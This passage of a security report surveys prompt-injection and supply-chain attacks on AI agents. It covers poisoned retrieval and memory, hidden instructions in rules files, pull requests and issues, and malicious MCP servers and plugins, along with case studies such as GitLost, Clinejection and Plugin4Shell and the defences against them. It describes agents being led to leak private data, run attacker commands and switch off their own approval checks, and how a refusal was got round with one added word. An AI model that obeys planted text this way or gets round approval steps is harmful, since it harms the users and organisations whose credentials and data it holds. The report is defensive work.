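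*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Limiting the search to documents the employee may open would not have helped, because the employee was allowed to open both the email and the files.

### Planted falsehoods

The passages in PoisonedRAG and the invented ticket about breakages contain false statements presented as fact but, unlike the EchoLeak email, no instructions. A filter that looks for instructions won't catch them, and training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't help either. The support agent is supposed to take the refund policy from what it retrieves, so it can work exactly as intended and still give the customer a wrong answer.

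A planted falsehood sometimes fails because it contradicts what the model learned in training. Qian found that about 18 per cent of failed attacks involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model kept to what it had learned. Training doesn't protect a small shop's return limit in this way, because the model probably never saw the limit, which may also have changed since.

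False statements can also lead an agent to act. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models network management tasks, along with tickets, logs and other documents. Half of the 80 attack scenarios used explicit instructions to break the rules, and the rest used plausible falsehoods, such as a claim that a manager had already approved a change. Across the 240 attempts, the undefended agents chose an unsafe action 82.5 per cent of the time. Marking the documents as untrusted cut this to 18.3 per cent. When ordinary software checked each proposed change against a separate approval record that the attacker could not edit, it blocked every unsafe action and allowed every properly approved change.

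The researchers gave the documents directly to the models, so the experiment did not test retrieval. The shop could copy the idea by having the refund tool compare the order date with a limit stored in the payment system. That would stop the payment, though the agent could still tell the customer she was entitled to a refund.

### Text that an agent saves and reuses

Many agents save notes at the end of a task and search them at the start of the next. Planted text that gets into these notes can keep influencing the agent after the original document has left the context window. *MemPoison* (2026) describes planting such notes through ordinary-looking conversation, so an attacker may not need a document.

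In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested what happened to planted text in five memory systems. They added the text once to a tool result, usually in the agent's first task, and then gave the agent further tasks, each with a fresh context window, so the text could affect them only through memory. Four of the systems stored the text in some form in nearly every run, and the fifth did so in 61 per cent. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8 to 21 per cent of later tasks. After they tuned the wording to each memory system, the range was 9 to 46 per cent.

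Later searches did not always return the stored text. In one banking run, a system saved the planted text word for word, but its search returned short extracted facts that left out the instruction. Competition from other stored content also reduced the effect. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack affected at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks. Because the runs were long, however, 45 per cent of those with one memory system still included at least one affected task.

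The planted text also spread within the memory, because an agent that acted on it might write a new note about what it had done that repeated the instruction. Even with untuned wording, 18 to 40 per cent of the later tasks that retrieved the planted text drew on such a copy or on an older note that the system had rewritten to include it. An employee who deletes the original ticket may therefore leave working copies behind.

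In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to plant false memories about a user, such as an invented preference for where to send exported files, by hiding text in documents that the user asked an assistant to read. When the false memory concerned preferences or conversation, GPT-5.5 saved it in 99.8 per cent of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2 per cent. When it was meant to change how an agent acted, the figures were 91.5 and 6.5 per cent. Later searches usually returned the memory if the new task was on a related subject, and seldom otherwise. Once the memory was in the context window for a related agent task, the six models acted on it 60 to 89 per cent of the time.

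Both studies followed the later sessions of a single user. Neither tested a shop whose software turns solved tickets into help articles, where the text could reach every customer who asked about the subject. That risk is inferred from how retrieval works, but the inference is strong because an article in a shared store is a possible result for every search. A customer's claim copied into an article also looks like the shop's own policy, so a rule that ranks staff articles above tickets would favour it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on memory.

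### What retrieval-side defences cost

The most direct defence is to let fewer people write to the knowledge base. The shop could have its agent search only articles written by staff, but it would lose the solved tickets, which often describe faults that no article covers. A compromise is to search tickets for help with repairs and take policy only from articles. It is harder to restrict sources this way for an assistant that searches email. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft responded to EchoLeak with options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, and note that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

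Staff can also review each text before it enters the store. This takes time, and a well-written falsehood is hard to spot by reading alone. Qian had ten people with experience in language research rate 600 passages. They flagged 56.7 per cent of PoisonedRAG's passages as suspicious, 14.7 per cent of Qian's more fluent ones and 7.3 per cent of genuine ones. The raters judged how suspicious a passage seemed, without checking its claims. An employee with the refund policy at hand should do better on claims about refunds, but not on a technical claim about a kettle that nobody in the office can check.

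Source labels let the search software or the model treat a customer's text differently from the shop's own. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists source-based controls among the available defences. These controls work only if the label survives when software splits, summarises or rewrites the text, which requires records that many data stores lack. Models also vary in how well they follow labels. Pulipaka and colleagues put markers around outside text and told the models never to save memories from it. The share of attempts that planted false memories about preferences and conversation fell from 99.8 to 4.6 per cent on GPT-5.5, but only from 99.4 to 69.6 per cent on GPT-5.4. When the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, the rate on GPT-5.4 rose back to 84 per cent.

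Automatic filters can reject genuine passages as well as planted ones. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting any document that contained nearly all the significant words of the query. The filter stopped every planted document that repeated the whole query. It hardly affected normal searches on one collection, but on the other, where queries averaged two or three significant words, it halved a standard measure of search quality. Planted documents with four of the query's words still got through for 78 per cent of queries on the first collection. A rule strict enough to cut that to 5 per cent made ordinary searches there nearly useless.

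*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports a similar problem with a more elaborate detector. With five retrieved passages, the detector had a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent and took 3.8 seconds per question. With ten, the rate rose to 58 per cent and the time to 10.1 seconds. The layered defence in *RAGuard* stopped all the measured attacks with little loss of search quality, but without it those attacks had succeeded at most about 10 per cent of the time.

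Another approach is to check the passages against each other. Qian had the model answer the question once from each passage separately and then took the majority answer, so that one planted passage had only one vote. In some tests Qian also added a keyword search and a second model that re-ranked the results:

| Defence | Questions where the reply endorsed the false answer | Time compared with no defence |
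|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Vote among 5 passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| Vote among 10 passages | 31.4% | 10× |
| Keyword search, re-ranking and a vote among 5 | 25.6% | 6× |
| Keyword search, re-ranking and a vote among 10 | 21.3% | 11× |

A customer waiting in a chat window would notice a reply that took six times as long. Voting also needs several genuine passages that agree on the right answer, and a shop may state its return limit in only one article. Two planted tickets in the results could then outvote that article.

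## How do repositories and documentation reach a developer's coding agent?

A coding agent on a developer's machine finds most of what it reads itself, by following a task from file to file, whereas a support agent receives outsiders' text when somebody writes to the shop or a search returns an old ticket. The coding agent usually starts in a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and the history of their changes. To fix the invoice bug, it might read the project's standing instructions, a dozen source files, the manual for a date library, the bug report and several error messages. Outsiders may have written part of any of these.

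Projects also bring in programs, such as libraries and plugins, that run under the developer's own account. These programs can do harm without influencing the model, so making the model more resistant to planted text does not protect against them.

### What a coding agent reads

| Input | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | How the software presents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Anyone whose changes the project accepts | At the start, before any work | As standing instructions |
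| Tool descriptions | The maker of each MCP server or editor extension | At the start, with the list of tools | As guidance on using the tool |
| Skills | Their authors, and whoever later controls their repositories | When a job matches the skill | As instructions for that job |
| File and folder names | Contributors, and maintainers of included libraries | With every request in some agents, otherwise when the agent lists a folder | As facts about the project |
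| Source comments and libraries' README files | Contributors and library maintainers | When the agent opens the file | As file contents |
| Documentation | The owner of the website or MCP server, and anyone who can edit the page | When the agent looks something up | As a tool result |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests | On a public project, anyone with an account | When the developer mentions one or the agent searches for it | As a tool result |
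| Error messages and test logs | The author of the program that failed | When a command fails | As a tool result |

A skill is a folder that gives an agent instructions, and sometimes scripts, for doing one kind of job. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, with a description, that other people review before it becomes part of the main code.

What an attacker has to achieve depends on how the software presents a passage to the model. An attacker who plants a sentence in a source comment has to get the model to mistake it for an instruction, whereas the model is supposed to obey whatever it finds in an instruction file. Even so, the experiments on role markers showed that the presentation does not guarantee how the model will treat a passage.

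### Instruction files

Many projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, such as which tests to run and which folders to leave alone. Codex looks for a file called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks for CLAUDE.md. Cursor and several other editors use rules files for the same purpose.

In 2025, Pillar Security showed that an attacker could hide instructions in the rules files of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and that the software then added them to every request it sent to the model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, looked for the same weakness in eight widely used coding agents, whose names they withheld while the vendors dealt with their reports. All eight read rules files from the project folder, and seven added the contents to the prompt without telling the user. One agent also kept its saved notes where an attacker who controlled the project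 could change them, while two others stored theirs outside the project folder, out of the attacker's reach. The researchers recorded which routes were open to an attacker but did not measure how often a model followed instructions planted through them.

Someone who can edit a project's instruction file can often edit its code as well, and opening a hostile project in an editor was dangerous long before agents existed. Lee and colleagues accept this and describe such an attacker as relatively strong. But unlike code, instruction files take effect as soon as the developer asks the agent a question about the project, even if nobody runs the project's code. They also look like documentation, which reviewers tend to read less carefully than code.

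Training a model to separate instructions from data doesn't help much here either. Lee and colleagues point out that such training cannot apply to rules files and tool descriptions, because these exist to instruct the model. The developer has to decide whether to trust the file before the agent loads it, and can't do so if the agent loads it silently.

### File names and borrowed code

People outside a project may control some of the files in its folder. Most projects use code from libraries, and Git, the program most developers use to track versions, lets one project include another's repository as a "submodule". If an invoice program includes a date library, the library's maintainer can't change the program's instruction file but can put any text in the library's own files.

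Three of the eight agents in *Takedown* added the contents of the user's open file to the prompt without asking. The other five read files through tools that needed the user's approval. Approval is a weak barrier here because a developer has no obvious reason to stop an agent from reading a library's manual.

Even an unopened file could carry an instruction. Three agents sent the model a list of file names with every request, including those in every subfolder. An attacker who maintained a submodule could write an instruction as a file name, and it would enter the context window with the developer's next request.

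### From planted text to a command

Coding agents usually ask for approval before they do something risky, such as running a command. Lee and colleagues looked for ways to get from planted text to serious damage without any approval. They managed to run commands of their choice on five of the eight agents in their default settings. On four, they could steal data from anywhere on the machine, not only from the project. They describe three of these attacks in detail:

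| Where the instruction was | What it made the agent do | Why the user saw no request for approval |
|---|---|---|
| A web page the agent fetched | Change a settings file in the project, then run a command | The agent could edit project files freely, and this one contained the switch that turned approval off |
| A file name in a submodule | Run a command | The software let the model say whether a command needed approval, and the planted text told it to say no |
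| An issue | Read a secret key from outside the project and put it into a diagram | The agent could read files anywhere, and drawing the diagram sent the key to the attacker in an image address |

Each attack began with the model following the attacker's instructions, but the rest depended on ordinary mistakes in the surrounding software, which programmers know how to correct. For instance, developers can block an agent from editing its own settings, or take the approval decision away from the model. One agent also let the makers of editor extensions decide whether their tools needed approval. Of the ten most-installed extensions that supply such tools in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, seven let their tools run without approval.

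The researchers reported 15 security issues, and vendors fixed two that are now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Vendors classed some other findings as intended behaviour. The researchers thought this was because the user starts the task in such attacks, and replied that developers routinely search the web and copy repositories. The researchers' argument is stronger, because an approval step is meant to catch commands the user did not want. If planted text can switch that step off, it has failed, whoever started the task.

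The study's count of five in eight describes coding agents as of September 2025, and these products change quickly. Because the agents are anonymous in the study, developers cannot check whether the one they use still has the flaws.

### Hidden text in a pull request

On 21 July 2026 the security company Manifold Security published a way to attack developers who use Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing work on it. *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes an attacker who opens a pull request with a small, unremarkable change and puts text in the pull request's description that the browser does not display. A colleague who reads the page sees a tidy summary, but an agent that fetches the description also receives the hidden text.

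In Manifold's proof of concept, a reviewer asked an agent to look at a pull request, and the agent followed the hidden instructions and leaked data from other projects. It could leak the data because it was using the reviewer's permissions, as Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*. The attacker only needed to be able to open a pull request. This is the confused deputy problem again. A reviewer who read the page carefully first would still have missed the instructions, because the agent was reading a different version of the text.

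Microsoft already had a safeguard that marked outside text as untrusted before it reached the model, but according to Underhill the marking was inconsistent. That is simple to fix, but the tests on planted memories showed that marking lowers the risk without removing it. Software that removed invisible text would only stop attackers from hiding their instructions, which they could still write in visible text. In this case a person chose to start the agent, whereas some projects have workflows that start automatically on every new issue.

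### Documentation from the web and from MCP servers

Libraries change after a model's training ends, so a coding agent that relies on what it learned may write code for an outdated version. To avoid this, developers let the agent look up current documentation on the web or through an MCP server.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) tested how such a server could attack its users. The researchers built one with two tools. The first returned genuine library documentation, and the second carried the attack but was presented as a way to send feedback. The server disguised its malicious instructions as company policy. The paper argues that an agent is likely to comply because the server has been useful so far, the instructions seem to come from the organisation, and the agent's job is to act on what it reads. A developer who tested the server before relying on it would have found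 the documentation correct.

Another weakness of checking the documentation in advance is that a page that was accurate when the developer read it may have changed by the time the agent requests it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the protocol, notes that a server's content can change at any time and that an attacker can adapt it to the situation. Such a change doesn't alter the repository, so the repository's history won't show it.

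Planted documentation can look harmless. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), the attacker edits only a project's setup instructions, so that an agent installs a package from the wrong source, under the wrong name or in a version with a known flaw. A package is published code that other programs can install. The attacker might register one whose name differs by a letter from a popular date library's, or run a package server and name it in the instructions.

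Setup instructions normally tell the reader to install things, so a filter that looks for orders aimed at the model would not flag this line, just as it would miss the invented refund policy in an old ticket. Human reviewers may miss it too, because many legitimate projects tell users to add a second package server. According to the paper, projects also often merge documentation-only changes automatically. Automated build systems may then install the package before anyone has seen the change.

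According to the paper, agents install what they are told to without the brief pause in which a person might notice a misspelled name. This is plausible for a developer who knows the library well, but less so for one who has never heard of it and copies the line from the page. Agent software could also compare a name with a list of well-known packages faster than any person. The attacker's advantage comes from agents installing packages unsupervised, which developers can change.

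### The 0DIN demonstration

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, combined setup instructions with an error message. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a small Python project with setup instructions to install some packages and then run an initialisation command once. Both steps are common in real projects.

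A developer gives Claude Code the repository's link and asks it to get the project running. The agent reads the files, installs the packages and tries to use the program, which fails because nobody has initialised it. The error message gives the command that will fix the problem, and Claude Code runs it, as it would for many harmless errors.

The command starts a setup script, which looks up a text record in the domain name system, the same system through which data left Salesforce in the SalesBleed attack. The script treats the record as a configuration value and executes whatever it contains. In the demonstration, the record contained an encoded command that connected the machine to an attacker's server and gave the attacker a live command line under the developer's account. The attacker could then read any passwords and keys in the developer's working environment and install a way to return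 later. The developer saw only two messages, that the platform was initialising and that the environment was ready.

The harmful command was in a record outside the repository, which the attacker could rewrite at any time without touching the project, so someone who inspected the repository would not have found it. However, the line that fetched the text and ran it as a command was visible in the setup script. A careful reviewer might have objected to that line, and a scanner could look for that pattern, so Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they say that no scanner would ever catch the attack and that every file would pass review.

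But even the careful reviewer could only have learned that the script would run something, not what. Looking up the record would not have been enough, because the attacker could leave a harmless value there during the review and replace it the next day. The agent could not have known what would run either, because nothing it read before running the command mentioned a connection to an outside server.

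The researchers present the case as indirect prompt injection, though the planted text was truthful in that the program did need initialising and the command did initialise it. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have lost control of the machine too. The agent made this more likely by going from the link to the command without anyone reading the script. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including any script it starts and anything that script fetches. They describe one chain of events with one agent, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

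### Code that runs whatever the model decides

Claude Code's only decision that mattered in the 0DIN demonstration was to run the setup command. After that, an ordinary program was in control, and the model's judgement could not have stopped it. Some attacks depend even less on the model's decisions. A package can contain code that runs during installation or when another program first loads it, and Git's configuration can also start programs. The high scores that vendors report for resisting planted instructions do not apply to code that runs in these ways.

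Developers often install MCP servers as packages. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives the example of the messaging service Slack, which had no official server at the time. Two unofficial packages with official-sounding names were available, and nothing in the install command showed that Slack had not made them. Installing such a package runs its author's code with all the user's permissions, before the agent calls any tool.

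Editor extensions carry the same risk, and there is a real case as well as demonstrations. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an extension for Cursor that used Claude Code's name. The extension installed a lasting back door through SSH, a standard system for logging in to a computer remotely. The attacker had to deceive only the person choosing an extension, not the model.

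Skills and plugins combine both kinds of danger because they contain text for the model to follow and may also contain programs. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, summarizes two earlier pieces of research. In one, AIR's researchers made a malicious skill that became popular and gave them control of more than 26,000 agents. The other described how 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the takeover of their repositories, which affected 134,000 agents.

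### Plugin4Shell

A plugin's owner can replace its code after it passes review. To prevent this, a marketplace, the catalogue listing where agents can fetch each plugin, can "pin" the plugin to one version. Git gives every saved version of a project a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents. An agent installing a pinned plugin is supposed to fetch only the version with the pinned identifier. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent says later changes to the repository cannot affect a pinned plugin.

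AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all asked Git for the pinned version but never checked what they received. Git lets a repository's owner name versions, so the owner could make it return different code by choosing a name that Git would confuse with the request. The agent then installed that code while its records still showed the version that someone had reviewed. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the swap required no click from the user.

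The repair is to compare the identifier of the code that arrived with the one in the catalogue and to stop if they differ. Only the agent's own software can do this reliably, because the substitution happens after the marketplace has done its part. AIR told all four vendors in June 2026, with mixed results:

| Agent | Fixed version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes do not mention it |
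| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the change publicly, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no sign of a fix in the public list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not repair it |

Digital Matters adds that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had no entry for the flaw as of mid-September. A company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install Claude Code's update quickly.

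The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline are exposed machines, not victims. An attacker must first control the repository of a plugin that people have installed, either as its author, through a stolen account or by taking over an abandoned project. For every affected agent except Gemini CLI, the repository must also be hosted somewhere other than GitHub, which rejects names that look like version identifiers. AIR has a reason to make the danger sound large, because it sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons and says neither was affected. But its earlier work on hijacked skills suggests that gaining control of a repository is not hard, and the two vendors' fixes confirm that the check was missing.

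An agent that verifies the pin gives its user the same files that the reviewer saw. This protects against changes made after the review, but not against a malicious instruction that the reviewer mistook for harmless guidance, or against anything the plugin downloads once it is running. Even if the setup script in the 0DIN demonstration had been pinned and verified, it would still have run whatever command the attacker put in the record.

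## What changes when a coding agent runs automatically on public issues?

The developer in the invoice example chose to show the agent a bug report and could have stopped the agent at any point. Many projects now use software that automatically starts an agent whenever a stranger opens an issue. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) lists jobs that projects give to such agents, including sorting issues, reviewing pull requests, changing code and helping with releases.

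### From a public issue to a running agent

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for automating a project's routine tasks. The project keeps a file, called a workflow, that names an event and the steps to run when it happens. When the event occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, which carries out the steps as a job. Programmers have long used workflows to test code and publish releases. These jobs need credentials, such as a token (a string of characters that works like a password) for the repository and others for the sites where the project publishes.

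Suppose the invoice project adds a workflow that has an agent sort bug reports. A stranger reports the wrong date, and the workflow puts the report's title and text into the agent's prompt. The agent searches the code for a likely cause, labels the report and posts a comment, possibly before anyone at the project has read it. This differs from a developer's session in three ways:

| | Developer's session | Automated workflow |
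|---|---|---|
| Who can start the agent | The developer | On many public projects, anyone with an account |
| Who watches it work | The developer, who may have to approve commands | Nobody, until someone reads the log or the result |
| Whose credentials it can use | The developer's | The project's or the organisation's |

The workflow's author has to decide in advance what the agent may do, because nobody approves its commands as it runs. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on such workflows, describes agents that hold a repository token, post comments that every contributor can see, and run commands on the runner. Some can also start other workflows. A single job can therefore meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

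Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker hid instructions in a part of the issue that browsers do not display, as in Manifold's attack on Azure DevOps.

### GitLost

In February 2026, GitHub released a preview of Agentic Workflows, which turns a team's plain-English description of a routine task into a workflow that runs an agent. On 6 July, *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) showed how such a workflow could publish the contents of a private repository. Levi leads research at Noma Security, which found ForcedLeak.

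The workflow in the demonstration started when an issue was assigned to someone. Its agent read the issue's title and text. It could reply with a comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma used its own repositories for the test, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026).

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. It included a question about the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. That file held only a heading and a few words, but the agent could have copied anything its token let it read.

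The model refused the request when it stood alone, but complied once the researchers put a single linking word in front, which made the request look like part of the current task. MCP Directory's *GitLost* (2026) reports that GitHub's content filter, firewall and a separate scan of the agent's output were also running, but none of them stopped the comment containing the data. The firewall was unlikely to stop it because the data left through GitHub's own comment feature.

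Several developers argued on the issue's page that Noma had created the problem itself. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository. The agent could open the private repository because the researchers had given it a separate token with wider access, which GitHub's documentation advises against. MCP Directory accepts this but replies that a demonstration has to set up the conditions it is testing. It suspects that some real organisations have done the same, since one broad token is more convenient than many narrow ones.

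The critics are right that a workflow without the extra token would not have leaked the file. GitLost therefore threatens organisations that combine a public trigger with broad read access, though Noma's test cannot show how many do. In that test, GitHub's other safeguards did not prevent the leak when the workflow had an overly broad token.

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the warning and did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. MCP Directory found no code fix either. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* (2026), a newsletter from a security vendor, later reported, without describing the change, that GitHub had updated its documentation.

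In September, *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported no confirmed use of Noma's attack outside the demonstration. Because an attack like this leaves a public comment behind, that is somewhat more reassuring than the lack of known victims after PipeLeak, where the data left unseen by email.

### Clinejection

Cline makes an open-source coding agent that had passed 5 million installations by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. The workflow pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

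Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw later that month and described it in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). An attacker could use an issue title to instruct the agent to install a package they had prepared, and the package's installation script would then run on the runner. Khan tried this on a copy of Cline's repository, and the agent installed his package every time.

The job that ran the agent had few credentials worth stealing. Its GitHub token let it read the code and write to issues but not change the code, and its only other credential was a key for Cline's Anthropic account. The credentials for publishing Cline were in another workflow, which released a test version every night.

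However, the two workflows shared a cache, which stores downloaded packages so that each job doesn't have to fetch them again. Nobody can overwrite an entry in this cache, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries as soon as the total exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker who controlled the first job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then store altered ones under the same names. The nightly workflow would load the altered packages and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

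Those credentials would also work for Cline's main releases. The marketplaces for editor extensions tie a token to the publisher, not to one product. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for its nightly and main versions.

Khan demonstrated the first step and worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files and from earlier cases in which he had used the cache technique. Someone else then attacked Cline itself:

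| Date in 2026 | Khan and Cline | The unknown attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately | |
| 2 January | Khan tests it on a public copy of the repository | |
| 28 January | | Opens an issue in Cline's real repository, with a title copied from Khan's tests |
| 31 January to 3 February | | Probably alters the cache, as nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing credentials | |
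| 17 February | Cline withdraws the package and revokes the token | Publishes a tampered version of Cline's command-line program |

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. He concluded that the attacker had probably found the flaw by watching Khan's account, since Khan's test repository was public. The attack began 12 days before Khan published his blog post, so the post did not start it. Cline had ignored Khan's private report and three follow-ups, but removed the workflow within 30 minutes of the post.

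Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff then deleted the wrong npm token while replacing the company's credentials, and left the exposed one working. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they still had working credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything.

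A week later, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The new version, which was available for about eight hours, also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline found that the program itself was identical to the previous release and that nobody had tampered with its editor extensions.

Cline has confirmed the flaw, the exposed token and the tampered package, but according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker got the token. Khan calls the issue-reading workflow the most obvious way in, and the failed release jobs showed signs of a cache-altering tool that he had published. Together with the copied issue title, this is strong circumstantial evidence that a planted instruction started the attack.

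Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter. The same account had attacked a test repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for security researchers, and OpenClaw is not malicious. But nothing in Cline's set-up would have stopped the attacker from using the same token to publish a program that stole passwords. Cline required a maintainer to approve its main releases, but anyone who held the token could publish to npm without going through Cline's release process.

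### The vendors' own workflows

Cline had given a publicly triggered agent far more tools than it needed, but companies that should know the risks best were also vulnerable. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, presented attacks on workflows run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the flaws were in the vendors' own repositories and default configurations. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged used them to steal credentials.

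Anthropic's workflow allowed certain Git commands without approval and checked the text of each one for signs of a hidden second command. Meged found that one permitted command had an ordinary option that could start another program, and the checks missed it. Anthropic then removed most of the permitted commands. Meged later found a way to read files outside the project folder, including the job's credentials, and publish them in the job's summary.

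After Anthropic closed that channel, Meged turned to a web tool that could contact about 98 approved sites without further permission. One of these sites displays public download counts, and he could have the agent encode a credential in those counts by choosing which files to request. Anthropic made three fixes in about three months.

Google's workflow for Gemini CLI started on every new issue and approved all of the agent's tool calls. Google had removed the credentials from the process in which the agent ran commands, but the agent could still read them from the parent process. Google responded by redesigning how Gemini CLI decides what to trust.

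OpenAI had divided the work between two agents. The first read the issue and classified it, ordinary software checked the classification, and a second agent with a GitHub token applied the label. But both agents worked in the same folder, so a hijacked first agent could give a correct classification and also leave an AGENTS.md file, which the second agent would load as standing instructions. OpenAI then ran the agents in separate jobs with separate copies of the project, and stopped the agent from changing AGENTS.md.

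The same kinds of mistake are common in other projects. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* examines 1,033 AI-assisted actions, the ready-made steps that projects add to their workflows. It then presents a tool that traces text from an issue, pull request or comment into an agent's prompt, and from there to a step that could do damage. The tool led to the discovery of 343 previously unreported vulnerabilities. One project can have several, so this is not a count of exposed repositories. The tracing shows that an attacker's words can reach the agent, but not how often a model would follow them.

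### Separating the reading job from the writing job

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it has (*Under the hood*, 2026). GitHub's main defense is to keep secrets away from the agent and only let it propose changes.

The agent runs in a job with read-only permissions. To post a comment or change code, it submits a structured request to an intermediary defined in GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026). A second job then checks the proposed output for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains. If the output passes, another job carries out the request with a token limited to that kind of change. A firewall also blocks outgoing traffic except to listed domains, according to *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic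 Workflows*.

This division fails if the agent can alter something that a more powerful job will later use. The first agent at OpenAI could do that through the shared folder, and Cline's agent could through the cache, even though its token could not change any code. Cline has since stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its stored npm tokens with proof of identity that GitHub supplies for each run, so there is no permanent token to steal. Cline removed its issue-reading agents and says any future ones will be read-only and unable to run commands.

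GitLost shows a different weakness, because Noma's workflow already used the divided design. The agent had only read access, and a separate job posted its comment. That job could post only one comment, but no rule prevented the comment from including text from a private repository. Levi, quoted in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, blames a mismatch between who grants an agent's permissions and who supplies its input. The organisation gives the agent access to its private code, but a stranger decides what the agent looks for.

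One remedy is to let a publicly triggered agent read only what the public can read. GitHub made this easier in June 2026 by letting agentic workflows use the temporary token it creates for each run, so teams no longer have to store a developer's long-lived token just to run an agent (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, GitHub, 2026). However, an agent limited to one repository can't check whether a bug comes from a private library elsewhere in the organisation. A team that needs such answers could instead have an employee approve each comment before it appears, though this would delay the first reply.

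The invoice project could avoid the choice by limiting its agent to picking one of ten labels. Ordinary software could then reject any other output before it reaches the writing job. A planted instruction could still make the agent choose the wrong label, but it could not make the agent post a private file in a comment for the stranger to read.

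## How often do these attacks succeed?

GitLost and the attack on Cline showed what a planted instruction can make an agent do, but not how often agents follow such instructions. Published success rates range from zero to nearly 100 per cent, sometimes for the same model. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker can revise a failed attack, and whether the vendor's safeguards are on. On one 2026 benchmark, the most resistant model followed about one planted instruction in 500, while attacks on some rival models succeeded up to 44 per cent of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts.

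### How a test works

A tester gives an agent a task, plants text in something the agent will read while doing it, and checks whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. For the kitchenware shop, the task could be to answer the complaint about the cracked kettle, with the planted text in an old ticket. A short program could then search the payment log for a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

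Testers can report the same results in different ways. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds 20 times, always in the same scenario. The attack success rate is 1 per cent if testers count successful attempts, but 10 per cent if they count scenarios with at least one success. Testers may also report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts.

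Some tests use fixed attacks written beforehand, so every model faces the same texts. In others, an adaptive attacker sees how the agent reacts and revises the text. This is closer to what a determined criminal would do, but it makes models harder to compare because each one faces different attacks.

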